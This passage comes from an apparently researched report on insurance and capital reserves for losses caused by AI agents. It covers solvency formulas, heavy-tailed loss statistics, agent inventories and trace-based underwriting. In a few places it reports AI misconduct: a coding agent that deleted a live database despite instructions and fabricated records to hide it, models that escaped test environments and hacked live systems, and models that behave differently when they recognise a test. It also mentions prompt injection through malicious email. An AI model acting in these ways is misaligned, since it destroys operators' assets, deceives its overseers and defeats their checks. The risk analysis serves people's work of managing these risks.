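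They then linked the two losses in different ways while keeping the correlation at zero. The true requirement was 0.617 under one link and 0.929 under another, but the formula gave 0.700 for both. Knowing the correlation exactly is therefore not enough to determine how much capital two risks need.

All of these losses had a maximum, which makes them a mild test. For two independent Pareto losses with the same tail index, the results at 99.5% are as follows, with the charge for one loss set to 1:

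| Tail index | True combined charge | Square-root formula | Simple addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.37 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.64 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.03 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.70 | 1.41 | 2 |

The mean is infinite in the last two rows, so the charge there is the whole VaR instead of the part above the mean. At an index of 3, the formula slightly overstates the charge needed. At 0.7, within the range that Chen and Wang found for cyber losses, it gives about half of what is needed. Correlation is undefined for an index of 2 or below, because calculating it requires a finite variance.

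Pfeifer and Strassburger consider setting every correlation to 1, which means adding the charges. The sum is always enough for a subadditive risk measure, but in their examples it was as much as 48% too high. They suggest using addition only for types of business where the square-root formula is badly wrong. The table shows that even addition falls short for VaR when the index is 1 or lower.

### What the standard formula would register if agents arrived

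A hypothetical insurer with $500m of non-life premiums and $400m of provisions has an operational-risk charge of $15m. The charge, which covers failed processes and legal risk but not damage to reputation, is 3% of premiums or 3% of provisions, whichever is larger. It stays at $15m if the insurer hands its claims department over to AI agents. If the savings let the insurer cut prices by 10% without gaining customers, premiums fall to $450m and the charge falls to $13.5m, even though the agents may have made the business riskier.

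Fast growth raises the charge by 3% of any premiums above 120% of the previous year's, so premium growth from $500m to $700m would bring the charge to $24m. This is a sensible rule to copy for agents, because a firm that doubles its deployments in a year has probably not doubled the staff who check them.

Customers' agents would affect the charge for non-life policies only through premiums and provisions. If policyholders start using agents under existing policies at the same price, the charge doesn't change. If the insurer sells explicit agent cover as general liability, each $10m of premiums adds $4.2m, the same as any other liability business.

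A separate charge covers man-made catastrophes. Its categories are motor, marine, aviation, fire, liability, and credit and suretyship, and none deals with software. For liability, the charge is a set percentage of the coming year's premiums. For fire, the insurer finds the 200-metre-radius circle that contains its largest concentration of insured buildings and assumes everything inside burns down.

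The fire rule is attractive for agent losses because it requires no estimate of probability, but it is hard to decide which deployments count as neighbours. If 600 of 1,000 policies cover agents on one base model and each has a limit of $10m, treating them all as neighbours gives a loss of $6bn. Few insurers could hold that much, and it is hard to imagine a defect that would trigger every policy in full. A narrower group might include only agents that run the same model version and have permission to move money.

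### Internal models and the insurer's own assessment

An insurer can replace all or part of the standard formula with its own internal model if its supervisor approves. An internal model can use skewed distributions, include the output of catastrophe models and treat agent failures as a separate risk. But the insurer also chooses the assumptions. Truran and Khan (2026), in *Insurance Supervision*, wrote to insurers' chief executives on behalf of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK insurers. They were concerned that some internal models assumed better underwriting results than the firms had achieved, which could make the SCR too low. A supervisor can challenge such a model by comparing its assumptions with the firm's record, but there is hardly any record for agent cover.

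Every insurer must also carry out an own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA) at least once a year and after any significant change in its risks. The board considers whether the SCR fits the insurer's business, including risks that the SCR leaves out. The rules prescribe no formula for this assessment. An insurer that has moved its claims handling to AI agents could include the new exposure in its ORSA long before the standard formula changed, but only if its board had recognised the risk. A supervisor that finds a serious mismatch between the SCR and an insurer's risks can require extra capital.

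### Evidence from stress

In May 2026 the PRA put 25 large insurers, including the Lloyd's market, through a three-week simulated crisis. It included a fall in financial markets, a ransomware attack on manufacturers, earthquakes, hurricanes and a UK windstorm. According to Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026), no insurer fell below its SCR. The market fall had the largest effect, lowering the sector's own funds from 183% of the SCR to 158%.

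This is reassuring about insurers but only weak evidence that the SCR is the right size. If the SCR stayed constant, the market fall used up a quarter of the amount meant to cover a one-in-200 year. The insurers also started well above the requirement. In the EU, EIOPA (2025) puts the median ratio of capital to SCR for non-life insurers at 214%. An industry that holds twice the required capital can get through a bad year even if the requirement is much too low.

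Reinsurance, which insurers buy to cover their own large losses, reduced the insured losses in the exercise by about 72%. For example, an insurer with $100m of claims would pay about $28m itself. If reinsurers failed to pay a quarter of what they owed, the insurer would pay about $46m. The SCR rules allow credit for reinsurance only if the insurer also counts the risk that the reinsurer won't pay. But some participants shared their reinsurance with other companies in the same group and could not be sure how much would be left for them.

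The ransomware losses most closely resemble losses from agents. They were fairly small before reinsurance but in the same range as the natural catastrophe losses after it, which implies that reinsurance absorbed a smaller share of them. Business Quarter reports that insurers' estimates varied considerably and relied heavily on judgement. Several insurers struggled to find out which technology their customers depended on. *Regulator finds general insurance resilient but flags data gaps* (Hughes, 2026) also reports weaknesses in cyber data. An insurer of agents has the same problem if it does not know which base model each policyholder's agents use. The PRA does not plan another such exercise before 2029.

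### One in 200 without 200 years of data

Twenty years of records have only a 9.5% chance of containing even one year as bad as the worst in 200. Two hundred years of records would still have a 37% chance of containing none. The SCR is therefore always an extrapolation, and the assumed shape of the tail can matter more than the data. Suppose the records establish firmly that the one-in-20 loss is $10m:

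| Assumed shape beyond $10m | One-in-200 loss |
|---|---|
| Normal, with a mean of zero | $16m |
| Pareto, tail index 3 | $22m |
| Pareto, tail index 1.5 | $46m |
| Pareto, tail index 1 | $100m |

One way to get more data from a short record is to start a new one-year window every day. Ten years of daily share prices give more than 2,000 windows, but these overlap heavily and cover only ten separate years. In *Solvency II Calibrations*, Mittnik (2011) criticised how regulators had calibrated the standard formula and argued that such methods could produce spurious VaRs and correlations. Pooling data from many insurers helps with independent losses such as house fires, but much less with a hurricane that hits all of them. Similarly, 1,000 deployments running for a year provide a lot of information about ordinary failures, but only one year's experience of the base model they share.

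Defenders of the one-in-200 standard can reply that regulators have to choose some level of safety, and that a common one makes insurers comparable. A lower level would be easier to estimate but would also allow more failures. Multiplying the 95% loss by a fixed safety factor doesn't avoid the problem, because choosing a factor of 1.6 or 10 amounts to choosing one of the rows above.

The 99.5% standard is meaningful as a target but much weaker as a description of what an insurer has achieved, and tests at that level have too little power to show whether the insurer has met it. The gap between target and achievement may be small for car insurance, which has decades of claims and a fairly thin tail. For agents, a reserve labelled "99.5%" would mostly reflect somebody's choice of tail index, so whoever sets the reserve should state that choice alongside the amount.

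### The rules and supervisors' warnings in 2026

The EU has nearly finished revising Solvency II. Member states must write the amending law, Directive 2025/2, into national law by 29 January 2027, and it applies from the next day, according to EU Monitor's *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025). The Commission published the detailed rules in February 2026, and EIOPA (2026) completed its part of the work in July. Debevoise's *European Commission Adopts Amendments to the Solvency II Delegated Regulation* (2026) summarises the Commission's rules.

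The changes mostly reduce what insurers have to hold. Mondaq's *EU publishes amendments to Solvency II and IRRD* reports that the cost-of-capital rate in the risk margin falls to 4.75%, which would reduce the $3m margin in the earlier example to about $2.4m. Another adjustment lowers the margin for long-term liabilities. Some life insurers will also be able to claim full diversification between two parts of their business that they previously had to treat separately. Ashurst's *Solvency II Delegated Regulation* notes new correlations for market risk. The 99.5% standard stays, and the revision does not add a charge for cyber risk or AI agents.

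The UK now has its own version, Solvency UK, whose reforms the PRA implemented in 2024. It keeps the one-year 99.5% standard but lowers the cost-of-capital rate to 4%.

Supervisors have begun to describe the risk from AI but have not put a figure on it. In December 2025, EIOPA listed ways AI could worsen existing weaknesses, including insurers acting alike because they use similar models, dependence on outside suppliers, and the growth of insurance against AI failures. In its July 2026 risk dashboard, EIOPA raised digitalisation and cyber risk to "high", partly because of advances in frontier AI (EIOPA (2026)). Truran and Khan told UK insurers that AI amplifies familiar problems such as inaccurate data and reliance on third parties.

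The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, is more specific about agents. It cites recent incidents that show how hard they are to control, individually and in groups, and warns that common technologies and providers are tying the financial system more closely together. The Bank may make AI the subject of its next system-wide stress exercise. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that officials worry about trading agents reacting to a shock in the same way, though the Bank had not yet chosen a topic. Such an exercise would at least produce loss estimates that insurers could compare, but for now each insurer has to price the exposure itself.

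### Choices for an agent reserve

A one-year horizon suits an insurer, which can usually reprice its policies at renewal and raise new capital within that time. For an operator, the horizon should be at least as long as it would take to refill the reserve after a large loss. Developers replace base models so often that a twelve-month estimate partly concerns models nobody has used yet, which is an argument for a shorter horizon. But a shorter horizon requires a higher confidence level to keep the same failure rate over time. A 99.5% standard applied every quarter allows about one failure in 50 years, and limiting failures to one in 200 years requires 99.87%.

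A firm that exactly meets a 99.5% confidence level each year has a 4.9% chance of at least one failure in ten years, if the years are independent. At 99%, the chance is 9.6%. The higher level can be expensive. For the example portfolio of 1,000 deployments, it raises VaR from $10m to $50m. Solvency II sets a high level to protect policyholders, who cannot easily judge whether an insurer is sound. Customers are in much the same position when an operator's agents handle their money, but an operator whose agents can damage only its own records could reasonably accept a lower level.

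Switzerland's insurance rules use 99% ES where Solvency II uses 99.5% VaR. As with the banks' move to ES, this makes little difference for normally distributed losses, but for a Pareto loss with an index of 1.5, the Swiss measure is about 1.9 times as large. The Swiss measure is the better choice for agent losses if a contract limit keeps it finite.

**Diversification credit.** This choice can outweigh the others when there are many deployments. If each of 1,000 deployments has an illustrative charge of $100,000 on its own, the square-root formula gives:

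| Correlation between each pair | Combined charge |
|---|---|
| 0 | $3.2m |
| 0.01 | $10.5m |
| 0.05 | $22.6m |
| 1 | $100m |

An operator with a few years of loss records could hardly distinguish a correlation of 0.01 from zero, yet the difference more than triples the charge. Without better evidence, the operator should add together the charges for deployments that share a base model, and take credit for diversification only between groups that share no model, cloud host or access system.

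## Counting deployments, exposures and past losses

Before doing any statistics, whoever sizes a reserve needs a list of the agents that could cause losses and a list of the losses that agents have already caused. An operator can compile the list of agents from its own systems. Existing lists of past losses are all short, and most of their entries don't give a dollar value.

### The inventory

The inventory has one entry for each deployment. These three illustrative entries show what it should record:

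| | Invoice payments | Software maintenance | Document summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Pays invoices of up to $20,000 each | Edits code, changes the live database | Reads files |
| Assets within reach | $4m bank balance | Customer database, $1.5m to rebuild | Confidential contracts |
| Can the operator undo an action? | Not once the bank has sent the money | Yes, from off-site backups | Nothing to undo unless text leaves the firm |
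| Use | 300 tasks a day | 40 tasks a day | 2,000 tasks a day |
| Base model | Model A, version 4.1 | Model A, version 4.1 | Model B, version 2 |
| Most the supplier would repay | $60,000 | $25,000 | $10,000 |

The payments agent could send out $6m a day (300 × $20,000), which is more than the $4m in the account, so one bad day could empty it. A daily cap of $250,000 would limit the worst day's loss to that amount. The operator can work this out without any loss data.

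The inventory should list the permissions that each agent's credentials actually grant. PocketOS's founder did not know that his token could delete data, so an inventory based on his beliefs would have missed that permission. Trout and colleagues describe a quick check called the "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three abilities: to process untrusted input, to see non-public data, and to communicate externally or make important internal changes. If an agent has all three, a malicious email could steer it into leaking or altering the data.

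In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) score actions from 0 to 1 by how hard they are for the operator to undo. Reading a file scores 0, writing to a file with a stored version history 0.1, deleting something that can be restored 0.7, sending an email 0.8, completing a payment 0.9 and deleting something permanently 1. They expect operators to change these default scores where backups or approval steps make a difference.

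Contract terms affect how much of a loss the operator could recover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and that other model developers offer similar terms. Under such a cap, the supplier in the first column would repay 1.5% of a $4m loss. The large developers do, however, cover customers against intellectual property claims. The entry should also record any insurance exclusion. The insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed one for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, and an operator whose policy has that wording should assume it will pay nothing.

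The operator can use the base model and version to find every deployment that one defect could affect and to match each past loss to the version that caused it.

Some agents will be missing from the list. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* that employees use public AI tools, and AI features built into other software, without approval. An operator can find some of this use in expense claims and access logs. Insurers see less of it, and CSIS notes that they collect little data on customers' AI use when they write a policy.

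### Units of exposure

A frequency needs a denominator. The example portfolio has four losses a year per 100 deployments, but a deployment may run twice a week or twice a second. The main alternatives are:

| Unit | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Every firm already reports it | The same for a firm with one agent or a thousand |
| Seats (people with access) | Easy to read off an invoice | An agent that runs unattended has no user |
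| Tasks | Close to the event that goes wrong | Firms define a task differently |
| Tool calls (single actions in other software) | Logs record each one | Most only read data, and an update can change the number per task |

The choice of exposure unit can double a forecast. Suppose the 1,000 deployments carried out 20m tasks and had 40 losses last year, and will carry out 40m tasks next year. Counting by deployment predicts 40 losses again, while counting by task predicts 80. Counting by tool call can make the forecast too low. If a new version of the agent needs half as many calls per task, predicted losses per task halve even if the agent is no safer.

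Trout and colleagues prefer direct measures of use, such as the number of model requests or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). An insurer could collect these automatically, much as car insurers collect driving data. Trout and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that use jumps when a firm moves from a pilot to full production, which revenue would hardly reflect. They acknowledge that tokens are an imperfect measure, because models that reason at length use many more of them for a small gain in performance.

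For an operator with good logs, the best unit is probably the number of actions that change something outside the agent, grouped by how hard they are to undo. All 300 of the payments agent's daily tasks would count, and none of the summariser's 2,000. The summariser could still leak a contract, so the operator would have to track that risk separately, by counting the confidential files it can access. An insurer that cannot see its customers' logs will usually have to use the number of tasks or spending on AI instead.

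### Loss records in late 2026

Public databases give the longest record. Hinton cites counts by MIT's AI Risk Initiative of 179 AI incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025. The 2025 figure is about a quarter higher than the 362 that CSIS cites from Stanford's AI Index. Both counts include deepfakes and chatbot errors along with any incidents caused by agents, and neither measures financial losses. Trout and colleagues know of almost no public database that gives the exact cost of an incident.

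Lawsuits come with dollar figures, but these are the amounts plaintiffs seek. Wolfe Research, cited by CSIS, estimates that consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits against US businesses in 2025, up 140% from 2024. Trout and colleagues searched George Washington University's litigation database and found 173 suits over generative AI for 2023 to 2025 combined. The gap shows how much the count depends on the definition of an AI case. Many suits settle privately, and others take years to resolve, by which time the base model involved may be out of use.

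Insurers' claims would be the best source if insurers could identify the ones involving AI. Allianz's *AI Risk* describes a large group of losses to which AI probably contributed, though nobody can prove it. Hinton reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, yet it is not among the top 20 causes in the insurer's claims data because many AI losses are classified under cyber, product liability or directors' and officers' liability. These categories are also changing. Cyber insurers have spent years defining a hack, and AI agents are making them reconsider that definition, according to Rooprai and Saini (2026) in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*.

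Allianz now sorts AI losses into four types by cause. Direct losses come from an AI system's own mistakes. Related losses come from legal or governance failures around AI, such as misleading investors about it. Accelerated losses come from criminals using AI, and dependency losses occur when reliance on AI makes some other failure worse. An agent reserve should cover direct losses, and also dependency losses if the business cannot run without its agents. In one case Allianz handled, an outage disabled the platform running a retailer's AI forecasting and warehouse systems, and staff had to go back to paper. Deepfake fraud belongs in the cyber budget, and counting it again here would inflate the reserve.

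Surveys fill some of the gap, but their results are hard to convert into loss frequencies. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at Lloyd's of London, polled its members in mid-2025 because the market had no underwriting or claims data on AI. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, in which one in five insurance professionals knew of clients with AI-linked losses. That result would imply a loss rate of about 0.2% per client if each respondent had 100 clients, but about 2.2% if each had ten.

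### Knight Capital and other anchors

An anchor is a well-documented loss from a neighbouring field that shows how large losses can be. The most useful one for agents is the loss at Knight Capital, a US trading firm. In August 2012 the firm installed new software on seven of the eight servers that routed its orders. Old code on the eighth sent millions of unintended orders to the market in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460m, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. (Knight's first estimate, $440m, is also quoted.) The software followed fixed rules and was not an AI agent, but it could spend the firm's money without anyone checking each order.

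An anchor can't be used to estimate how often such losses occur, because nobody has counted the firms that ran similar software for years without trouble. The range of losses also depends on which anchors are chosen. CSIS describes AI losses as spanning six orders of magnitude, from the C$812 that Air Canada owed after its chatbot misstated a refund policy to the $1.5bn that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. That settlement concerned how Anthropic obtained training data, which has little to do with an agent's mistakes. But the Air Canada and Knight losses are nearly as far apart, so the wide range is probably real.

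### Losses that nobody records

Large losses are more likely to become public than small ones, so public records can badly distort an estimate of the tail. For example, if losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $10,000 and a tail index of 1.5, one in 1,000 exceeds $1m. If every loss above $1m becomes public but only 1% of smaller ones do, one in 11 public losses will exceed $1m. An insurer that applied the severity distribution of public losses to its own customers' true loss frequency would expect about 90 times as many losses above $1m as it should. It is safer to use public records only for losses above a size at which reporting is nearly complete.

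Reporters cover more AI failures when AI is in the news, and may ignore them once they become routine. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting is the larger effect. Firms also have a reason to keep quiet about their own failures.

Other losses go unrecorded because nobody has noticed them. A failing agent often keeps running and produces plausible but wrong results. Trout and colleagues cite a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database despite an instruction to change nothing, then invented about 4,000 records to cover up the deletion. Slow discovery makes the latest year look better than it was. If an operator finds half its losses in the year they happen and the rest in the next year, 20 losses recorded so far for the latest year mean that about 40 occurred.

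An operator can fill in the missing dollar values in its own records. For every failure, it should record the staff hours, refunds, lost sales and legal fees, along with the base model version and the log of what the agent did. One firm will rarely see enough large losses to learn from, so pooling data across firms matters. Cyber insurers began pooling their data in 2021 through a company called CyberAcuView. CSIS proposes a national incident database for AI, modelled on aviation's confidential reporting system.

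### Incidents per unit of use

Trout and colleagues tried to measure whether AI is becoming safer per use, as deaths per mile does for road safety. Their incident index averages four series: public incidents, lawsuits, OpenAI's disclosures and Anthropic's disclosures. Their usage index averages the number of Gemini users, ChatGPT users, ChatGPT messages, tokens processed and business spending on AI models, with spending counted twice. Each series is meant to start at 1 in 2023.

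By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, growth of roughly 100% and 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues recalculated this ratio with one or two series left out, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception left out both public incidents and lawsuits, so the incident index used only the companies' disclosures and rose 146-fold. They attribute this to missing data for 2023. Anthropic's series has no usable starting value because one of its two parts is zero for that year and the other is blank.

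A bigger weakness is that the company disclosures in the index include hardly any losses to businesses that run agents. They cover banned accounts, removed content and reports of child abuse material, and some of these are harms that the company prevented. Most of the usage series track consumers. The result also depends on which series are compared. Public incidents per dollar of business spending fell by 91% in two years, but OpenAI's moderation actions per ChatGPT message fell by only 12.5% in one year. Trout and colleagues call the conclusion directional because it rests on three annual data points.

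Even if the falling rate is accurate, it would not justify a smaller reserve. If the example portfolio followed both indices, its number of losses would rise from 40 to nearly 80 in a year. At an unchanged $50,000 per loss, the expected loss would rise from $2m to almost $4m.

Trout and colleagues also argue that the worst losses are growing. They cite Air Canada's refund in 2022 and a solar company's 2025 lawsuit against Google, which alleged that false AI-generated claims had cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. They also cite wrongful-death suits that could each settle for millions or tens of millions, and add that AI systems' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability.

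Part of this pattern would appear even if the risk of each incident stayed the same, because the largest loss tends to grow with the number of incidents. With Pareto losses, the typical size of the largest of n losses grows as n^(1/a), where a is the tail index. With 3.8 times as many incidents, the largest loss would typically rise 2.4-fold at an index of 1.5 and 6.7-fold at 0.7. The rise from Air Canada to the later cases is far steeper, but these are chosen examples, not the largest loss of each year, and most involve chatbots. A better reason to expect larger losses is that agents have permissions that chatbots lacked. An operator can check this by adding up the assets its agents can reach every quarter.

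### Estimating losses from agent logs

Xu and colleagues propose a way around the shortage of claims, which they call trace-economic underwriting. A trace is the log of what an agent did during one task. Their method turns it into an expected insured loss in five steps:

1. Sort each action into a class, such as read, write, delete or payment.
2. Give it scores for how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when in the task it came and how clearly the log ties any damage to the agent. Take a weighted sum and multiply it by the irreversibility score, so that an action with no lasting effect scores zero.
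3. Combine the action scores into a trace score R, which is 60% of their average plus 40% of the average of the worst fifth.
4. Convert R into a chance of failure, p = 1/(1 + e^(3 − 6R)).
5. Multiply p by the average payout after the deductible and limit, using a severity assumed for that type of customer and task. Reduce the result if the evidence that the agent caused the damage is weak.

In their worked example, an agent fixes some date-handling code and then makes a bulk change to a live database. Eight of its ten actions score zero, the code edit scores 0.081 and the database change scores 0.621. They calculate a trace score of 0.29 and a 22% chance of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453.

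That calculation uses only the worst action for the tail, but the worst fifth of ten actions is two actions. Averaging the two, as step 3 requires, lowers the chance of failure to 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800. The agent would then stay below the 15% threshold at which the example calls for someone to step in. The formula is evidently sensitive to details that a user could easily overlook.

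**Pricing.** Xu and colleagues simulated 25,000 tasks. One flat premium for every customer differed from the true expected loss by $17,700 on average, and premiums based on traces differed by $569. A strong result was likely because the simulator generated both the traces and the "true" losses from the same hidden failure probability. Much of the gain may not need traces, since an insurer could use a basic inventory to tell a customer with financial tasks from one with document tasks. The assumed severities average $501,000 for financial tasks and $4,100 for document tasks, and the assumed failure rates are 15% and 7%, so the expected losses are about $75,000 and $290.

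**Control.** More accurate premiums do nothing to prevent losses, so Xu and colleagues also tested rules for stopping an agent before a risky action. They used 1,000 real traces from SWE-smith, a public collection of coding-agent logs:

| Rule | Share of tasks with an intervention | 95% ES per task |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0% | about $11,000 |
| Step in at every deletion, database or financial action | 25.7% | $5,018 |
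| Follow a panel of AI reviewers | 51.3% | about $3,100 |
| Step in when the expected saving exceeds the cost of review | 18.8% | $3,069 |

The last rule cuts the tail loss by 72% with the fewest interventions. The agents' behaviour is real, but the dollar losses and the share of each loss that a review would prevent are assumed. The risk score is also only a modest predictor of failure. On 5,000 coding traces, a randomly chosen failed task had a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In customer service, a low score may even indicate failure, because the agent was blocked from acting.

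A further simulation estimated how often a year's premiums would cover claims and administrative costs with no other capital. Under a formula that underpriced the tail, they did so in 1.7% to 4.5% of runs. Adding 30% of each task's 95% expected shortfall to the premium raised this to 23.8%, and adding all of it raised it to 79.8%, though the higher premiums drove some customers away. Premiums would still fall short about one year in five, far more often than the one-in-200 solvency standard allows, so an insurer needs capital however good its pricing is.

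The severities remain the main weakness. No body of agent claims exists, so Xu and colleagues assigned severities by scenario and checked their scale against 31 public anchors, including Knight Capital. An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but the reviewed audit rated the reasoning behind the loss fully sound in only 54% of cases and partly sound in the rest. Xu and colleagues accept that the audit does not validate the dollar amounts, and they present their results as a way to compare policies, not as final prices.

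They also limit the method to agents with a defined role, since a general-purpose agent has no comparable past tasks. Their theorem on how much data is needed assumes a maximum loss. Doubling that maximum, with nothing else changed, means the guarantee requires 16 times as many past tasks, so it is of little use for heavy-tailed losses unless they are capped at a low amount. An operator could still use the trace scores to decide which actions to review, and replace the assumed severities with ones based on its own asset inventory.

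### Evaluations and near misses in place of claims

Insurers have priced new risks before without past claims to go on. Trout and colleagues recall that early nuclear insurers estimated about one serious accident every 400 reactor-years, which later proved to be the right order of magnitude. A government report of the time had estimated one every 20,000 reactor-years.

One suggestion for agents is to use tests as a substitute for claims data. Performance evaluations run an agent on realistic tasks to estimate how often it fails. Red teaming, in which testers try to make the agent do damage, gives an idea of how bad a failure could be. Both apply to the current version of a specific system, whereas claims data describe older ones.

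Tests measure common failures better than rare ones. If an agent completes 3,000 test tasks without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 (at 95% confidence). At that rate, the payments agent, which handles 300 tasks a day, would fail about twice a week. The illustrative portfolio had two losses per million tasks, and showing with the same confidence that an agent does no worse would take 1.5m tests without a loss. Red teaming is also limited, because it finds only the damage that testers think to attempt. A cap on payments therefore gives a more reliable upper limit on the size of a loss than testers' failure to make the agent overspend.

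Near misses are more common than losses and come from real conditions. Suppose an operator records 50 a year and judges that each had a 2% chance of turning into a loss. That implies an average of one loss a year, even if none has happened yet. The 2% is a judgement, but the operator can improve it by noting what stopped each failure and how often that safeguard has failed before.

In the most prominent near misses of 2026, AI models escaped their laboratory test environments and hacked into live systems, as Hinton reports. Recamara (2026) discusses what the cases involving Google's and Anthropic's models mean for the insurance market in *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers*.

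These cases happened in laboratory tests, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such incidents occur in ordinary business use. They do show a gap in the inventory, because an entry for any of these tests would have wrongly stated that the agent could reach no outside systems. An agent with an internet connection can harm strangers who have no contract with the operator, so no contract limits their claims.

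Test results can also mislead because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. If a new version causes less damage in tests than the old one, it may be safer or just better at recognising tests, and only safer behaviour would reduce an operator's losses. An operator that estimates loss frequency from tests should compare the estimate with the frequency in a sample of logs from real use, and use the higher figure if they differ.

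## Fitting a distribution to few and extreme losses

A firm can use a list of past losses to estimate its losses in a one-in-200 year. The standard method is the loss distribution approach, an actuarial technique that many banks adopted in the 2000s for operational losses. When losses are heavy-tailed, the estimate depends mainly on the tail index, and a few dozen losses leave the index so uncertain that the estimate could be a tenth of the correct figure.

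### From single losses to an annual total

The approach uses one distribution for the number of losses in a year and another for the size of each loss. Shevchenko (2009), in *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk*, describes the common version, in which the number of losses follows a Poisson distribution. This is the right distribution if losses occur independently at a steady average rate. With an average of 50 a year, about 95 years in 100 would have between 36 and 64 losses. A simulation then combines the two distributions:

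1. Draw the number of losses for one year.
2. Draw a size for each of those losses.
3. Add up the sizes to get the year's total.
4. Repeat at least 100,000 times and sort the totals. With 100,000 simulated years, the 99.5% VaR is the 500th largest.

The method usually assumes that losses are independent of one another and that their number is unrelated to their size. Ames, Schuermann and Scott (2015), in *Bank Capital for Operational Risk*, doubt both assumptions. They give the example of careless mortgage lending before 2008, a single widespread practice that led to many legal claims. A defect in a base model shared by many agents could likewise cause many related losses, so the example below covers only ordinary, unrelated failures.

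### One large loss dominates a bad year

Suppose losses above $10,000 have become more frequent in the portfolio of 1,000 deployments and now average 50 a year, with sizes that follow a Pareto distribution. All the figures are illustrative.

A rough answer is possible without a simulation. When the tail is heavy, a terrible year is nearly always one with a single enormous loss, not one with unusually many losses. The portfolio has about 10,000 losses in 200 years, so the one-in-200-year total is roughly the size that only one loss in 10,000 exceeds. *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010) credits this single-loss approximation to Böcker and Klüppelberg. For Pareto losses it is:

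VaR ≈ m × (λ/(1 − q))^(1/a)

Here m is the smallest loss counted, λ is the average number of losses a year, q is the confidence level and a is the tail index. In the example, the formula becomes $10,000 × (50/0.005)^(1/a). The year's other losses also cost something, so a better estimate adds 50 times the mean loss:

| Tail index a | Single-loss figure | 50 times the mean loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
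| 3 | $0.2m | $0.75m | $1.0m |
| 2 | $1.0m | $1.0m | $2.0m |
| 1.5 | $4.6m | $1.5m | $6.1m |
| 1.2 | $21.5m | $3.0m | $24.5m |
| 1 | $100m | infinite | none |

The approximation is poor when the tail is fairly light. At an index of 3, the single-loss figure is less than an average year's total losses. Adding the two together still gives a slightly low estimate, because ordinary variation in the number and size of losses can push a one-in-200 year above $1m. The approximation also gets worse at lower confidence levels. At 90% and an index of 1.5, the single-loss figure is $0.6m, less than half of an average year's losses. At an index of 1 there is no finite mean to add, but losses smaller than $100m would contribute about $4.6m a year on average, so a reasonable total is $105m.

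The single-loss figure depends much less on the number of losses than on the tail index. At an index of 1.5, doubling the number of losses raises the figure by 59%, while lowering the index to 1.2 multiplies it by 4.6.

### The Hill estimator and its error

Analysts usually estimate the tail index with the Hill estimator. They divide each loss by a threshold, take the natural logarithm of each ratio, average the logarithms and divide one by that average. Suppose a firm has had five losses above $10,000: $12,000, $15,000, $22,000, $40,000 and $180,000. The logarithms are 0.18, 0.41, 0.79, 1.39 and 2.89. Their average is 1.13, so the estimated index is 0.88. Without the $180,000 loss, the estimate would be 1.45. The mean is finite only when the index is above 1, so that one loss determines whether the fitted distribution has a finite mean.

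If losses are Pareto, these logarithms have an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. The average of k of them therefore has a relative standard error of 1/√k, and the estimated index has a standard error of about a/√k, or 0.4 for the five losses above.

One year of the example portfolio gives 50 losses. If the tail index estimated from them is 1.5, its standard error is 0.21 and its 95% interval runs from about 1.08 to 1.92. The single-loss figure is $49m at the lower end of that interval and $1.2m at the upper end. Adding the mean of the other losses raises these figures to about $55m and $2.3m.

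More data would narrow the interval only slowly. Ten years of losses would put the single-loss figure between $2.8m and $8.4m. Estimating it to within 10% would take about 14,500 losses, or 290 years at the present rate. Agents also change too fast for a long record to describe one risk. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, and they expect actuarial models to lag behind.

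### Choosing a threshold

Small losses rarely follow the same pattern as large ones. The peaks-over-threshold method therefore fits a distribution only to losses above a chosen threshold. A theorem from the 1970s justifies it: for a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution (GPD):

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

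The shape ξ is one divided by the tail index a, so a shape of 1 or more means an infinite mean. The scale β stretches or shrinks the distribution. An ordinary Pareto distribution above a threshold u is the special case in which β equals u/a.

Letting β vary improves the fit just above the threshold but makes the tail estimate less certain. The standard error of the shape parameter ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k. With 50 losses and an estimated tail index of 1.5, the 95% interval for the index widens to between 0.9 and 4.9, so we cannot tell from the data whether the mean is finite.

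According to Chen and Wang, analysts choose the threshold for the Hill estimator by plotting the estimate against the number of losses included and looking for a level stretch. For the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, the estimate settles at about 0.85 once the plot includes the largest 5% of costs. For AT&T's share price, it never settles. A common rule of thumb is to use the largest 1% to 5% of the data, but 5% of the example portfolio's losses in a year is only two or three losses.

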